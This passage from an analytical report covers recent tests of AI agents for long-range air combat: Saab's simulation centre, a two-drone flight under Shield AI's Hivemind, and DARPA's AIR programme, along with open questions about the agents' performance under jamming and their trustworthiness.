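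Saab's new computing centre may speed up the work. According to AIN, it can run a one-hour flight test a billion times in the time the older system took to run it 1,200 times. That would let engineers retrain an agent quickly after a change of missile or tactics, though it would not show them how an enemy's missile performs.

### Two drones under Hivemind

On 26 October 2026, two uncrewed FQ-44A jets, built by the American company Anduril and controlled by Shield AI's Hivemind software, flew together over a test range in Nevada. *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026), a Greek-language article, reports that they flew in formation and performed coordinated manoeuvres for combat beyond visual range, and that the flight was announced on 9 November. According to an automatically generated summary beside the article, an operator on the ground gave the jets general instructions but did not guide them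 continuously.

Of the recent flights, this is the closest to the team combat that researchers simulate, because two real aircraft had to coordinate. Shield AI doesn't use reinforcement learning for everything, so some or all of Hivemind's coordination may have been hand-written rather than learned. It is also unclear whether anyone played the enemy. This matters because two aircraft can carry out a planned manoeuvre together and still be unable to adapt when an opponent disrupts it.

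### DARPA's AIR programme and its open questions

DARPA's programme for long-range combat, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), will use the VENOM F-16s to test several AI agents in flight and then move on to fights involving several aircraft. DARPA wants human pilots to eventually command teams of uncrewed aircraft, including the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft. In September 2026, Aviation Week still described combat beyond visual range as the next step after dogfights, despite the long-range tests of December 2022.

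Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed AIR until July 2026, thought AI could help people deal with the complexity of long-range combat but said "many hard questions remain" about its performance and trustworthiness in the "extreme fog and friction of modern warfare". His successor, Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland, called the VENOM flights "an early glimpse" of how AI agents might change air warfare.

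Flight tests could partly answer the question about performance. DARPA could fly the same agent with good data, with one sensor missing and under jamming, and publish how much the missing sensor and the jamming reduced its performance. Saab's runs without command-and-control data were a step in this direction, but Saab did not publish separate results for them. Tests with several aircraft could also show what happens when the radio link between them fails halfway through an attack.

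Trustworthiness is harder to measure. A pilot who commands four drones can't check each decision, so they need to know when the agents are likely to be wrong. An agent that wins 90 percent of its fights but gives no warning before it loses the rest may be less useful than one that wins 80 percent and reliably breaks off when its information is poor. None of the five simulation projects in the table tested for trustworthiness.
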